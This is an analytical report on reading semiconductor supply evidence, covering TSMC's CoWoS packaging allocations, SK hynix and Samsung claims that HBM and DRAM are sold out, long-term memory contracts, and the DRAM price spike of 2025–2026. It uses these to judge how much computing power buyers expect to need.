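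A customer's share of TSMC's revenue is a poor guide to its share of TSMC's packaging. Analysts quoted by TrendForce estimated that Nvidia would pay TSMC about $33 billion in 2026, or 22% of TSMC's revenue. TSMC's results and guidance now imply revenue of about $176 billion for the year. If Nvidia still pays $33 billion, its share of revenue is closer to 19%. Its share of CoWoS packaging must be far higher, because most of TSMC's other revenue comes from chips that don't use CoWoS.

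Custom accelerators are harder to trace because the customer on TSMC's books is often the company that helps design the chip. Google's TPUs appear mostly under Broadcom and partly under MediaTek, so an increase for MediaTek might be new demand from Google or work moved from Broadcom. Amazon has its own design company, Annapurna, which according to Chen gained N3-class wafer capacity in 2026 after Amazon expanded its chip designs. More wafers will presumably require more packaging, but the gain Chen reported was in wafers.

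AMD is the other company whose share seems to be growing. *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026) reported a Morgan Stanley forecast that AMD would use more CoWoS in 2027 and that Nvidia's share would fall. The bank attributed this to demand for processors that run AI agents. TSMC also said on the July call that it was balancing its wafers between accelerators and ordinary processors. So some of the growth in CoWoS capacity may go to chips that aren't accelerators.

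A change in customers' shares of capacity is easy to misread. If Nvidia has 60% of 100,000 wafers a month in one year and 55% of 165,000 in the next, its share falls but it receives about 91,000 wafers instead of 60,000, roughly half more. A headline that TSMC had "trimmed" Nvidia's allocation would be accurate but would not be evidence of weaker demand. If TSMC gives AMD another 5,000 wafers that it would otherwise have sold to Nvidia, total demand has not changed. Total capacity is the first figure to check for evidence about expected computing power, followed by the number of wafers each customer gets.

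### Are customers asking for too much?

Wei believes that customers' forecasts add up to more than the customers will need. In July, Wei told analysts that every customer tells the truth, but "all the truth together is not a truth". For example, several chip designers may each honestly expect to win the same cloud company's next order.

TSMC therefore reduces the total before it builds and checks whether customers can use the chips. In July Wei said TSMC was following the progress of AI data centres, including their buildings, locations and racks, so that chips would not end up in storage. By October it had sent its own teams to the US to examine construction and power supply, and it reported that the cloud companies were well prepared.

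Other evidence on construction is less reassuring. ServerNews' *TSMC направляет «разведчиков» в США* (2026), a Russian article based on a story in The Register, cited reports from June that builders had started work on only half of the US data centres due to open in 2026. Both findings could be right, because TSMC was describing large cloud companies, whereas lists of planned data centres include many speculative projects by smaller developers. If a site is late, its owner may also be able to install the chips elsewhere.

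TSMC has an obvious reason to reassure investors, but it would also bear much of the loss if it built too much capacity, so its checks deserve some weight. But they can't show whether a cloud company will find enough paying users for the data centres it builds.

TSMC's own orders are a more ambiguous indicator. In July equipment makers were still waiting to learn how TSMC would divide its 2027 orders among them, though they had seen its estimate months before. They worried about having to cut prices to win orders and about delivering late. Until TSMC signs, its estimate is only a forecast it has shared with suppliers, and the chipmaker that Terwiesch and colleagues studied cancelled almost half of its planned tool orders.

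But this delay probably reflected bargaining rather than doubts about demand. DIGITIMES reported that construction crews were working around the clock on nearly all of TSMC's new factories and that the company's packaging plans had not changed. An empty factory is expensive and TSMC cannot cancel it, so the buildings are better evidence of its intentions than the unsigned tool orders.

Rumours of cut orders have a poor record so far. In January 2025 analysts reported that Nvidia was reducing its CoWoS orders. Jensen Huang replied that Nvidia was moving from CoWoS-S to CoWoS-L, the version Blackwell needed, and that its total use of CoWoS was increasing. Capacity roughly doubled that year, and Nvidia's sales kept growing. The rumour may have been correct about CoWoS-S, but it was misleading about demand. A future report of a cut could still be right, so it is worth checking whether it covers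 only one version, customer or supplier, and whether the orders have gone somewhere else.

Reported price rises are weak evidence that the shortage is real. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* relayed a supply-chain report in October that TSMC might charge up to 20% more for CoWoS, which TSMC had not confirmed. Price increases for advanced wafers in 2026 averaged only 3 to 5%, according to TrendForce. TSMC would be unlikely to consider a 20% rise if it expected customers to leave, though some of the rise may just cover more expensive tools.

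TSMC's restraint on prices may be more informative. Wei told analysts that TSMC would not raise prices four- or fivefold, because its customers could not survive that. This keeps customers' goodwill, but it also forces TSMC to ration its output, which encourages customers to exaggerate how much they need. Memory makers have raised prices much further, so for the same shortage, customers probably inflate their forecasts to TSMC more than their forecasts to memory makers.

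TSMC's response to Intel's rival packaging is another clue to whether TSMC's own packaging capacity is short. Intel's latest version, EMIB-T, embeds small silicon bridges in the substrate, so it doesn't need a large interposer. AsiaAI.FYI describes it as an alternative for custom chips from customers such as Google and Amazon. When analysts asked about the threat in July, Wei welcomed it. He said TSMC's packaging was so tight that it was limiting its customers' growth, and that extra packaging elsewhere would help TSMC sell more wafers. A company with spare packaging capacity would be much less likely to welcome a competitor. But packaging is a small part of TSMC's business, so it had less to lose than Wei's answer might suggest.

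EMIB-T also makes duplicate orders easier. A chip designer could now reserve packaging capacity at both TSMC and Intel and decide later which to use, although it would have to design the package twice, which is slow and expensive. An accelerator packaged by Intel may still need dies from TSMC, so if total packaging bookings grow much faster than the supply of N3 wafers, some of them are probably duplicates.

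Customers' forecasts are almost certainly inflated, but TSMC probably isn't building too much capacity, at least for 2027, because it builds less than customers ask for. An analyst on the July call suggested that demand for TSMC's most advanced wafers exceeded supply by 30 to 50%. Wei gave no figure but called the gap very big. If the same range applied to packaging, customers could cut their requests by roughly a quarter to a third before TSMC had spare capacity.

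By October the gap had not obviously closed. 郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*, reported that customers were still raising their requests for wafers and that Wei could not tell whether the gap would widen or narrow. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reported that TSMC had not raised its planned investment even though it expected more sales. This may be only weak evidence that the gap was closing, because little of the year was left in which to spend more and TSMC had begun to describe tool supply as tight. In July it had expected no bottlenecks in its expansion.

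### How far ahead the queue reaches

Packaging tools take seven to nine months to arrive, and TSMC then needs perhaps another three to install and test them. A tool needed by the end of 2027 therefore has to be ordered by about the end of 2026. Confirmed tool orders extend about a year ahead, and the estimates TSMC shares with its suppliers extend nearly two.

TSMC makes some other decisions further in advance. It started work on its new packaging factories well before ordering the tools to fill them, and Wei told analysts that a new generation of wafer technology takes five to seven years to develop and bring to volume production. But TSMC can leave a factory shell empty for a while, then fill it quickly or slowly as demand changes. Wei said the schedule for the company's investment in Arizona also depends on the market.

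Nobody has to order packaging tools in 2026 for accelerators that will ship in 2029. Even if an AI lab privately expected to need ten times as much computing power that year, TSMC could wait until 2028 to order most of the tools. The lack of a surge in tool orders today is therefore almost no evidence about a takeoff at the end of the decade. Buyers have to decide much earlier on memory, because contracts run for several years, and on turbines, which take about six years to arrive.

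The short lead time also has an advantage, because lead-time stretch can add little to a queue of less than a year and forecasts can soon be checked against results. The queue for tools had probably not grown much by October, when Tom's Hardware reported that tool lead times had stretched to eight months, since that is within the range equipment makers gave in July. If the wait rose to 15 months while toolmakers kept up their output, that would suggest TSMC or its rivals had started to order much more. An increase in TSMC's target for the end of 2027, like the earlier one from 110,000 to 130,000 wafers, would be a clearer sign, and it should show up in the supply chain within months.

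## Reading claims that high-bandwidth memory is sold out

Memory buyers commit much further ahead than packaging buyers do. On 28 October 2026, SK hynix told investors that it had effectively sold all the DRAM and HBM it will make through 2029, according to 권 and 박 (2026) in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"*, a Korean report on its earnings call. SK hynix was counting sales it was still negotiating as well as signed contracts, as 박 (2026) reported on the day of the call in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 물량 사실상 완판"*. If all those sales were firm, they would be some of the best public evidence of how much computing power buyers expect to need at the end of the decade.

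### How companies make HBM, and why supply grows slowly

HBM starts as DRAM wafers much like those for ordinary memory. The manufacturer etches thousands of holes through each die, fills them with copper so that signals can travel vertically, and grinds the dies thin. It then stacks 8 or 12 of them on a base die, which handles traffic between the memory and the processor. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* reported that stacks had reached a height limit of 775 microns, so adding layers will require thinner dies or thinner joints.

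Chiam and colleagues estimate that HBM takes about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM. The two main reasons are that the vertical connections take up room on each die, leaving less for memory, and that one bad layer can ruin a whole stack. If each layer, together with its joint, has a 98% chance of working, only 78% of 12-layer stacks will work (0.98^12). Suppose an HBM die needs twice the area per bit and faults waste a third of the bits. The wafer area per good bit is then 2 / (2/3), or three times that of ordinary DRAM.

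The ratio will probably get worse. *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"* (권, 2026) reports that Samsung expects larger dies and extra wiring steps to limit supply of the next two generations, HBM4E and HBM5. *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026), the fullest account of SK hynix's October call, reports that the company told investors more factories do not automatically mean more supply.

Samsung said on its July call, which 董 also covered, that new wafer capacity takes more than three years from building a factory to making chips in it. In October, Samsung said higher spending in 2027 would add little to its 2028 output, according to The Korea Daily's *memory semiconductor LTA* (2026).

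Stacking and testing capacity can grow within months. In November, SK hynix was discussing orders for bonding, cutting and inspection tools to install in the first half of 2027, according to equipment suppliers quoted in *“AI 불확실 우려에도 수요 견고”…SK하이닉스, HBM4 생산능력 더 키운다* (권, 2026). The tools would go into spare space at a site in Cheongju, which at full use could turn more than 20,000 extra wafers a month into HBM. Those wafers have to come either from SK hynix's new M15X factory, due to reach full capacity by the end of 2026, or from lines that now make ordinary DRAM. A company can therefore raise HBM output even in a "sold out" year by making less ordinary DRAM.

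### How the sold-out date moved

SK hynix's HBM has been sold out continuously since 2023, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix: "HBM Supply Shortage Expected to Continue Until 2027"* (2025). In 2023 and 2024 it was generally sold out about a year ahead. In October 2025 the company described its HBM, its other DRAM and its flash storage chips as "virtually sold out" through 2026, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix's memory chips sold out through next year upon strong demand* (2025). A year later, the sold-out date had moved by three years.

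| Date of claim | What SK hynix had sold | Distance to the end of the period | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 and 2024 | The next year's HBM | About a year | Annual negotiations |
| October 2025 | HBM, other DRAM and flash through 2026 | 14 months | "Virtually sold out" |
| October 2026 | DRAM and HBM through 2029 | 38 months | Signed agreements plus volumes under negotiation |
| October 2026 | HBM for 2027 | 14 months | Volumes and prices agreed with main customers |

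The last row is the best comparison with earlier years. The strictest measure counts only HBM with both a set volume and a set price. By that measure, SK hynix was selling about as far ahead in October 2026 as it had been a year before. Over the summer it had also built up longer and looser commitments. In June, 박 reported that Nvidia and SK hynix had announced an agreement of two years or more, and that Broadcom was securing memory for 2029. According to industry sources cited in *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply* (Han, 2026), memory makers had finished much of their negotiating over 2027 capacity by August.

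As with Nvidia's supply commitments, longer contracts can explain a later sold-out date even if buyers want no more memory per year. The later date still suggests that buyers expect to need at least the memory they signed for, because a buyer that expected AI spending to collapse in 2028 would be unlikely to sign for that year. It doesn't show how much more they expect to need.

SK hynix also moved its forecast for the end of the shortage from 2027 to 2030. Samsung was more cautious in October, when it expected supply to stay tight in 2028 based on the views of market research firms.

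### Taking the October statement apart

Suppose SK hynix can make 100 units of memory a year from 2027 to 2029. It has signed agreements for more than half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028, or more than 50 units a year. It gave no figure for 2029, but it plans to keep a similar share under contract in the longer term, and its agreements typically run for five years. If about half of 2029 is also covered, SK hynix has contracts for roughly 150 of the 300 units, and whether it is sold out depends on negotiations for the other 150.

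SK hynix told investors that the volumes under negotiation reflect specific purchase plans and are very likely to become sales. Specific plans deserve more weight than general interest, but the chipmaker that Terwiesch and colleagues studied also had specific plans, down to the individual tool, and cancelled almost half of them. If half of the negotiations fell through, SK hynix would sell 225 units, or 75% of its output, and would have to find other buyers for the rest.

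SK hynix also said on the same call that it intends to keep the capacity outside its long-term agreements flexible so that it can respond to the market. That is hard to reconcile with "sold out", because capacity it has already sold isn't flexible. Most likely, customers have asked for enough memory to fill that capacity, but SK hynix has not promised it to them. If so, "sold out through 2029" is partly SK hynix's own sales forecast.

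The "more than half" figure is the firmest of the long-range numbers, but it covers total capacity and doesn't separate HBM from ordinary DRAM. Contracts could cover nearly all of the HBM and little of the ordinary DRAM, or the reverse. The split matters for estimates of computing power because a shortage of HBM directly limits the number of accelerators, while ordinary DRAM also goes into phones and PCs.

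The number of SK hynix customers with agreements rose from 10 to 14 in one quarter, according to Nexithon Technologies' *SK hynix sold out its memory through 2029* (2026), a company blog post. These customers include large cloud companies, so SK hynix doesn't depend on Nvidia alone. But the number of customers is a poor measure of volume, since four small buyers might add less than one large one. The customers' plans may also overlap, because a cloud company and the firm that designs its accelerators could each sign for memory meant for the same machines.

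The last figure, that customers are asking for more than twice as much HBM as SK hynix can supply, is the easiest to inflate. Customers pay nothing to make a request, so they can play the rationing game described earlier and make the same request to other suppliers. Duplicate requests have become easier as Samsung has caught up. Samsung believes its share of the HBM market now matches its share of the DRAM market, and analysts at Bernstein estimated that Samsung's HBM sales passed SK hynix's in the third quarter.

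Suppose the industry can make 100 stacks, 40 each at SK hynix and Samsung and 20 at Micron, and buyers need 120. Because the buyers are unsure who will deliver, they ask each company for twice what it can make. All three can then truthfully report that demand is double supply, though buyers need only 20% more than the industry can make. In December 2025, Micron told investors that it could meet only half to two-thirds of demand from several key customers. The same customers may have been asking SK hynix for the same memory, so Micron's report does not corroborate SK hynix's figure.

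The previous section offers a rough check, because an accelerator needs processor wafers as well as HBM. On TSMC's July call, an analyst put demand for its most advanced wafers at 30 to 50% above supply. If the supplies of wafers and HBM were roughly in balance, buyers could use at most 1.5 times the available HBM, and a quarter or more of the HBM requests would be surplus. HBM may be scarcer than wafers, which would make the surplus smaller, but the requests to TSMC are probably inflated too, which would make it larger. Real demand for HBM is more likely to exceed supply by tens of per cent than to be double it.

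If so, SK hynix has less protection against a slump than its figure implies. Customers could halve their plans before any HBM went unsold if real demand were twice supply, but a cut of more than about 23% would leave some unsold if it were only 1.3 times supply.

### What the contracts require

Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026), which summarises SK hynix's own release, describes prices that follow the market within a range agreed with each customer. The information on Samsung's terms comes mostly from its July call.

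| | SK hynix | Samsung |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Customers signed by October 2026 | 14 | 10, with 10 more in talks |
| Typical length | Five years; some customers want longer | Five years, with yearly talks about adding another |
| Share of capacity | More than half in 2027 and 2028 | Target of 60 to 70% by 2030 |
| Price | Moves with the market within a range | Minimum price for mainstream products |
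| Money in advance | Deposits | Large prepayments, spread over the contract |
| HBM for 2027 | Volumes and prices agreed | Sold out at target prices |

The missing terms are the size of the deposits and the penalty for taking less than agreed. Samsung declined to disclose the amounts, citing confidentiality, but as of July it had received about a quarter of the prepayments its customers had agreed to make. Suppose a customer signs for $50 billion of memory over five years and agrees to prepay 10%. A quarter of that prepayment is $1.25 billion, or 2.5% of the contract. If the customer then walked away, it would lose between 2.5% and 10% of the contract's value, plus any penalty. The exact share would depend on whether Samsung could collect the rest of the prepayment. If the contract is take-or-pay, the loss could be most of the price. Without the penalty terms, an outsider can't tell which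 estimate is closer.

The price rules make the agreements somewhat better evidence of need. A buyer that signs at a fixed price may only be protecting itself against higher prices. If the price follows the market, that motive is weaker, and the buyer mainly gains the memory itself. Samsung's minimum price is stronger evidence still, because a customer that signs will overpay if the market falls below it. But the minimum also gives customers a strong reason to renegotiate in a slump, and Microchip's experience in 2023 suggests that a supplier will often let them.

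Customers would find it harder to back out of orders for memory designed specifically for them. SK hynix used to design the base die itself, but customers now ask it to include their own circuits, according to 권 (2026), in *SK하이닉스, AI '공급의 벽' 첫 제시…"수요 감당 어려워"*. Nobody else could easily use those stacks, so SK hynix would have good reason to insist on strict terms. As this kind of HBM spreads, orders for it should become more informative than orders for standard parts.

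Requests for longer contracts are more ambiguous. Samsung's existing customers have asked for much longer extensions than it expected, and for more memory within the contract periods they have already agreed, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "메모리 장기공급계약 10곳 완료…추가 10곳 협상 중"*. These customers know how quickly they are using their memory, which suggests the requests reflect real need, but they also know that Samsung has little left to sell, so they may be asking for more than they need.

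Samsung's yearly talks with customers about extending their contracts could become a useful early warning. A customer whose contract runs to 2031 would show a change of mind by declining to add 2032, probably long before it cancelled any orders, if it ever did.

Phone, car and network equipment makers are now asking Samsung for these contracts too, presumably because they fear that AI buyers will leave them short. Alpha Spread's *SK Hynix Inc*, a summary of the company's October 2025 call, reports that customers were already placing advance orders for conventional memory in response to shortages. A rise in the number of long-term agreements can therefore reflect fear of shortages among companies that expect to need no more memory than before.

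Micron also has long-term contracts, at least with Nvidia, which has signed with Samsung and SK hynix too. Nvidia's plans therefore appear in all three order books, and adding the contracts together will overstate demand if some are duplicates. Nvidia's own supply commitments don't show whether orders are duplicated, because the total would include any duplicates.

### New factories as evidence

SK hynix's investment plans are more cautious than its sales claims. It is bringing forward construction of the building frames at its new sites in Yongin and Cheongju, but it will open the clean rooms in stages and install equipment as demand requires. It presented this staged approach as its answer to the risk of oversupply. A company that had really sold everything through 2029, and had requests for twice as much, might be expected to install equipment as fast as it could get it.

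Ordinary caution explains most of this. A memory factory's building takes longer to put up than its machines take to install, but the machines usually cost much more. By finishing the building early and waiting to buy the machines, SK hynix can respond quickly if demand is strong and avoid most of the spending if it isn't. That would be sensible at almost any level of confidence short of certainty. Samsung plans to do nearly the same, securing clean-room space first and adding equipment according to demand. TSMC can also leave a new building empty for a while.

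SK hynix seems to have few doubts about 2027. It expects to invest well above its 2026 level that year, and in November it was discussing stacking and testing tools, some of which it wanted by the end of March. It held those talks despite a fall in AI shares and the crisis over Nvidia's leadership. It has kept its options open for 2028 and 2029, which fits with having only about half its capacity under contract. The company would show real doubt if it left a finished clean room empty while still describing its output as sold out.

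SK hynix also plans to return about 100 trillion won (roughly $75 billion) to shareholders for 2026, more than the record third-quarter operating profit reported in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (Nam, 2026). The payout is only weak evidence that the company doubts the orders and lacks good uses for the money. It ended September with nearly 99 trillion won more cash than debt, and extra cash would not make a factory that takes three years to build open much sooner.

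Contracts and new factories are no longer independent evidence of demand. Memory makers used to build first and look for buyers later. An SK hynix marketing manager said in October that the company now secures demand through long-term agreements before it invests. This should reduce the risk of overbuilding, but it also means that a new factory may add little evidence beyond the contracts. If customers have exaggerated their needs, the factory plans will rest on the same exaggeration.

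SK hynix describes fast but not explosive growth. It quoted market researchers who expect spending by the largest cloud companies to rise by more than 60% in 2027, and the market for AI data centre infrastructure to grow by about 40% a year until 2030. At that rate, the market would be 3.8 times as large in 2030 as in 2026. SK hynix expects industry-wide DRAM sales volume to rise by only about 25% in 2027, because supply cannot grow faster. AI buyers can still increase their purchases by much more than 25% by outbidding phone and PC makers.

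Investors seem to doubt that the boom will last until 2030. On 30 October SK hynix's shares were 52.5% below their high for the year and Samsung's were 39.9% below, despite record profits at both. The Korea Daily attributed this to worries about the cost of AI investment and about new supply, including from Chinese competitors. TrendForce expects new factories to start supplying significant amounts of DRAM around 2028. If they do, the contracts for 2028 and 2029 will be seriously tested for the first time at about the time the shortage eases.

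### Buyers who accept less memory

Some of the best evidence that the shortage is real comes from buyers who have changed their products to use less HBM. SK hynix confirmed in October that some customers were moving from 12-layer stacks to eight-layer ones. Earlier press reports named Nvidia as one of them and also described a lower bandwidth target for its HBM4. Nexithon Technologies put the bandwidth cut at 13%.

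SK hynix sees the change as a way to build more accelerators from a limited supply, according to 권 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "HBM 12단→8단 하향은 공급 부족 때문…고객 주문 2배"*. Ninety-six memory dies can make eight 12-layer stacks or 12 eight-layer stacks. Shorter stacks also fail less often. If each layer works 98% of the time, as in the earlier example, the same dies yield about 60% more working stacks. Each shorter stack holds less memory, but newer dies partly make up for that. If an HBM4E die held a third more than an HBM4 die, an eight-layer HBM4E stack would hold 89% as much as a 12-layer HBM4 stack.

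A buyer's decision to accept a lower memory specification is stronger evidence of a shortage than a large request, because an accelerator with less memory or bandwidth is harder to sell against a rival's, and changing the design takes engineering time. A company that only wanted a larger share of the supply would have no reason to do this. A hoarder would probably prefer the best parts, since they keep their value longer.

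Other explanations are possible, and SK hynix has an obvious interest in preferring its own. HBM has become expensive, so customers may be using less of it to protect their margins. Taller stacks are harder to make, and some suppliers may have struggled to deliver them. A lower bandwidth target would let through chips that narrowly missed the old one, which suggests a manufacturing problem as well as a shortage. Nexithon Technologies thought Nvidia cut the target to qualify more memory. If so, the cut is still evidence of need, because Nvidia wanted more HBM than its suppliers could make to the original standard.

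The number of stacks should help separate these explanations. If a customer moves from 12 layers to eight and orders the same number of stacks, it needs a third fewer dies, and its demand for memory has fallen. If it orders 50% more stacks, it is using the same number of dies to build more accelerators. SK hynix reported that its outlook for HBM demand was unchanged and that it had planned for the extra base dies and stacking work that shorter stacks require. Its discussion of stacking tools in November fits that account, although it would also need the tools for ordinary growth. A customer that chose shorter stacks in 2026 didn't have enough memory for accelerators it meant to ship within a year or two, so its choice is very weak evidence about 2029.

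## Reading memory price spikes

Many customers still buy memory a month or a quarter ahead, and research firms publish the prices. These prices change within weeks of a shortage, long before manufacturers would change their factory plans. The best-known DRAM price rose about 21-fold between March 2025 and November 2026. Demand rose far less, but even a moderate shortage can multiply the price of something buyers can't easily do without.

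### Contract prices and spot prices

Most news reports quote prices from DRAMeXchange, a division of TrendForce. DRAMeXchange's *FAQ* defines a contract price as one that a buyer and a seller agree on for a set quantity over a set future period, usually two weeks to a month. The spot price is the price on the open market, where chips trade among distributors, brokers and module makers, which mount memory chips on the boards that plug into a computer. Only about 5 to 10% of DRAM output reaches the spot market. The update schedule in the table comes from DRAMeXchange's *Price Information Center*.

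| Price | Main buyers | Updated | How far ahead it looks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spot | Module makers, distributors, brokers | Three times a day | Immediate delivery |
| Contract, PC DRAM and basic flash | PC and memory-card makers | Monthly | About a month |
| Contract, phone memory and data centre drives | Phone brands, server makers | Quarterly | About a quarter |
| Price range in a long-term agreement | Cloud companies, Nvidia | Not published | Up to five years or so |

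DRAMeXchange estimates contract prices by surveying buyers and sellers, and it leaves out special deals with strategic customers. Its monthly figures therefore probably omit the largest AI contracts.

The two parts whose prices make the headlines are also old. One is an eight-gigabit chip of DDR4, the generation of PC memory before the current DDR5. The other is a 128-gigabit chip of NAND flash, which keeps data when the power is off and is used in memory cards and USB drives. Jang (2026), in *PC DRAM Prices, Which Had Slowed, Are Rising Again*, reported that memory makers were phasing out DDR4 and concentrating their flash production on newer designs. Both prices therefore rose partly because makers were moving away from old products, and they would have risen to some extent without AI.

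### Prices from 2025 to November 2026

The DDR4 contract price was $1.35 in March 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *PC DRAM Prices Up Sevenfold in a Year*. It rose 50% in July, according to Asia Business Daily's *DRAM Fixed Transaction Price Surges for Fourth Consecutive Month in July*, and in October it passed $7 for the first time since 2018 (Financial News, 2025). By February 2026 it was $13 (Financial News, 2026). It was flat in March, then rose by about a quarter in each of April and May to reach $20, according to Asia Business Daily's *What Will Retail Investors Do With No Ammo Left?*. It rose more slowly over the summer, to $24 in July according to LongPort's *South Korean Memory Prices Rise Again!* and $26 in September according to *A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October* (Rojas, 2026).

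In November the DRAM price rose only 1.8%, to a record $28, while the flash price fell for the first time in 23 months, according to Eastmoney's *NAND合约价23个月来首次下跌！存储超级周期见顶之争升温* (2026). The flash chip had cost $2.18 in January 2025, according to Ehsan's *Is the Memory Chip Boom Over?* (2026). The spot prices below come from Financial News, DRAMeXchange's *Daily Express* (2026), TrendForce and 권's *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족* (2026).

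| Month | DDR4 contract | DDR4 spot | Spot / contract | Flash contract |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2025 | $2.10 | $2.40 | 1.1 | |
| July 2025 | $3.90 | | | |
| October 2025 | $7.00 | $8.95 (5 November) | 1.3 | |
| December 2025 | $9.30 | | | |
| February 2026 | $13.00 | | | $12.67 |
| April 2026 | $16.00 | | | $24.26 |
| May 2026 | $20.00 | $33.60 | 1.7 | Above $26 |
| July 2026 | $24.00 | $42.08 | 1.8 | $30.05 |
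| September 2026 | $26.00 | $44.54 (1 September) | 1.7 | $30.61 |
| November 2026 | $28.00 | $42.71 | 1.5 | $28.20 |

The 2025 spot prices are for a slightly slower version of the chip. At contract prices, the DDR4 chips for a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory cost about $22 in March 2025 and $448 in November 2026.

TrendForce's quarterly averages cover more of the market, and the increases they show peaked earlier. Contract prices for conventional DRAM (all DRAM except HBM) rose by a record 90 to 95% in the first quarter of 2026. The *DRAM Market Report* (2026) from Mobius Materials, a components trader, cites a TrendForce forecast that server memory prices would rise by 13 to 18% in the third quarter. For the fourth quarter, TrendForce expected conventional DRAM prices to rise by 10 to 15%.

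### How a small shortfall multiplies the price

Suppose memory makers move 10% of their ordinary wafers to HBM. The supply of ordinary memory falls by 10%. HBM needs about three times the wafer capacity per gigabyte, so its output rises by only a third as many gigabytes as ordinary memory loses. New factories cannot fill the gap for years, so the price of ordinary memory has to rise until buyers purchase 10% less than they had wanted.

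How far it rises depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases fall for each 1% rise in price. If the elasticity stays constant,

new price / old price = (amount wanted at the old price / amount available)^(1 / elasticity)

With an elasticity of 0.2, the price rises by 69%, since (100/90)^5 = 1.69. Nobody's need for ordinary memory has grown in this example.

| Elasticity | Price after supply falls 10% | Excess demand that would double the price |
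| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 2.9 times as high | 7% |
| 0.2 | 1.7 times as high | 15% |
| 0.5 | 1.2 times as high | 41% |

So a doubled price could mean that buyers want only 7% more than suppliers can make. Elasticity is probably low at first, because a phone maker can't redesign its phones in a month and memory is a modest part of their cost. It rises as memory becomes a larger share of the cost and buyers have time to adapt, which is one reason to expect price increases to slow even if AI demand keeps growing.

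The actual figures follow the same pattern. Global DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier, but shipments had grown by only about 4%, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*, so the average price must have risen about 4.5-fold. With an elasticity between 0.1 and 0.2, buyers would have wanted roughly 20 to 40% more memory than a year earlier if prices hadn't changed. With an elasticity of 0.5, they would have wanted more than twice as much. These elasticities are illustrative, and the result is quite sensitive to them. But none of them implies that demand rose 4.5-fold.

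Stockpiling can have the same effect for a while. If buyers raise their stocks from four weeks' supply of memory to eight over one quarter, their purchases that quarter rise by 31% (4/13), even though they use no more memory than before. The extra demand disappears once the stocks are full. Asia Business Daily's *DRAM Fixed Transaction Price Soars 27% in May* attributed an early part of the price rise to companies stockpiling during a pause in US tariffs.

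The shift to HBM probably explains the start of the price rise better than its later stages. In the second quarter of 2025, the latest type of HBM cost more than four times as much per bit as DDR5, according to TrendForce figures in I-Connect007's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices*. Although HBM needs three times the wafer capacity per bit, it then earned about a third more per wafer. But DDR4 now costs $28 for eight gigabits, or $3.50 per gigabit, and EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives TrendForce's 2027 range for HBM4 as $3 to $5.50 per gigabit. On those figures, HBM would earn less per wafer than ordinary memory.

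This comparison makes ordinary DRAM look more attractive than it is, since DDR4 is unusually scarce and large customers presumably pay less. Still, SK hynix reported an operating margin of 80% for the third quarter, with growth led by server DDR5, according to Evertiq. Memory makers now have a good reason to keep wafers on ordinary DRAM, except those needed to supply the HBM they have promised customers.

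By then cloud companies were also bidding directly for ordinary memory. TrendForce attributed the third-quarter price rise mainly to North American cloud companies, which ordered more server memory after finishing their long-term agreements, according to Yicai's *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026).

### OpenAI's letters of intent

On 1 October 2025 OpenAI announced that Samsung and SK hynix had signed letters of intent to supply memory for Stargate, its data centre programme. The announcement included a future production target of up to 900,000 DRAM wafers a month, about 40% of world output by common estimates at the time. It gave no prices, delivery schedule or penalties, which puts these letters one step above a shared forecast in the earlier ranking of commitments.

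Memory prices had already been rising for six months when these letters were announced, though many accounts of the shortage start with them. The DDR4 contract price rose 3.8-fold between April and September 2025 and about 2.1-fold in the five months after the announcement. But the record quarterly rise in the wider DRAM market came in early 2026. TrendForce had first forecast a rise of 55 to 60% for that quarter, so buyers were probably more anxious than it expected. The letters may well have contributed, because a company that hears one customer wants two-fifths of the world's DRAM has an obvious reason to order early. But cloud companies were expanding at the same time, and there is no good way to separate the two effects.

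A non-binding letter can therefore raise the price for all buyers. The higher price then looks like confirmation that the huge order was real, even if other buyers' reactions caused the entire increase.

It isn't clear how much memory OpenAI has received since then, but industry totals limit the possible amount. DRAM shipments rose only about 4% in a year, so Samsung and SK hynix can't have added anything close to 900,000 wafers a month. They could have diverted some wafers from other customers, but diverting two-fifths of world output would have required much deeper cuts elsewhere. Some of OpenAI's memory also arrives inside accelerators that Nvidia or a cloud company has paid for, so the 900,000 wafers probably overlap with those companies' orders.

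### Separating AI demand from panic and restraint

Memory prices can rise because AI companies need more memory, because worried buyers hoard it, or because suppliers hold it back. These causes often occur together, but each affects inventories, order cancellations and new supply differently.

| Evidence | AI demand | Panic buying | Supply restraint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inventories | Low everywhere | Low at memory makers, high at buyers | High at memory makers, or idle production lines |
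| Spot and contract prices | Contract price catches up with spot | Spot price falls back first | Both stay high, with few trades |
| Orders that one buyer drops | Another buyer takes them | Few takers | Suppliers cut output to match |
| New Chinese output | Sells without discounts | Sells only at a discount | Takes customers from the established makers |

The location of memory stocks in autumn 2026 was consistent with hoarding, at least by PC makers and Chinese cloud companies. An analyst at KB Securities put memory inventories at a record low of under 10 days, presumably meaning stocks held by memory makers. But Ehsan reported that PC makers were carrying extra inventory, and *삼성·SK, 내년 낸드값 하락 전망…D램 상승 폭도 줄어* (권, 2026) listed excess stock among the reasons Chinese cloud companies were cutting orders. In mid-November, spot sellers were lowering prices to clear stock while buyers waited for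 further falls, according to *D램·낸드 현물가격 약세…값 내려도 구매자 '관망'* (서, 2026).

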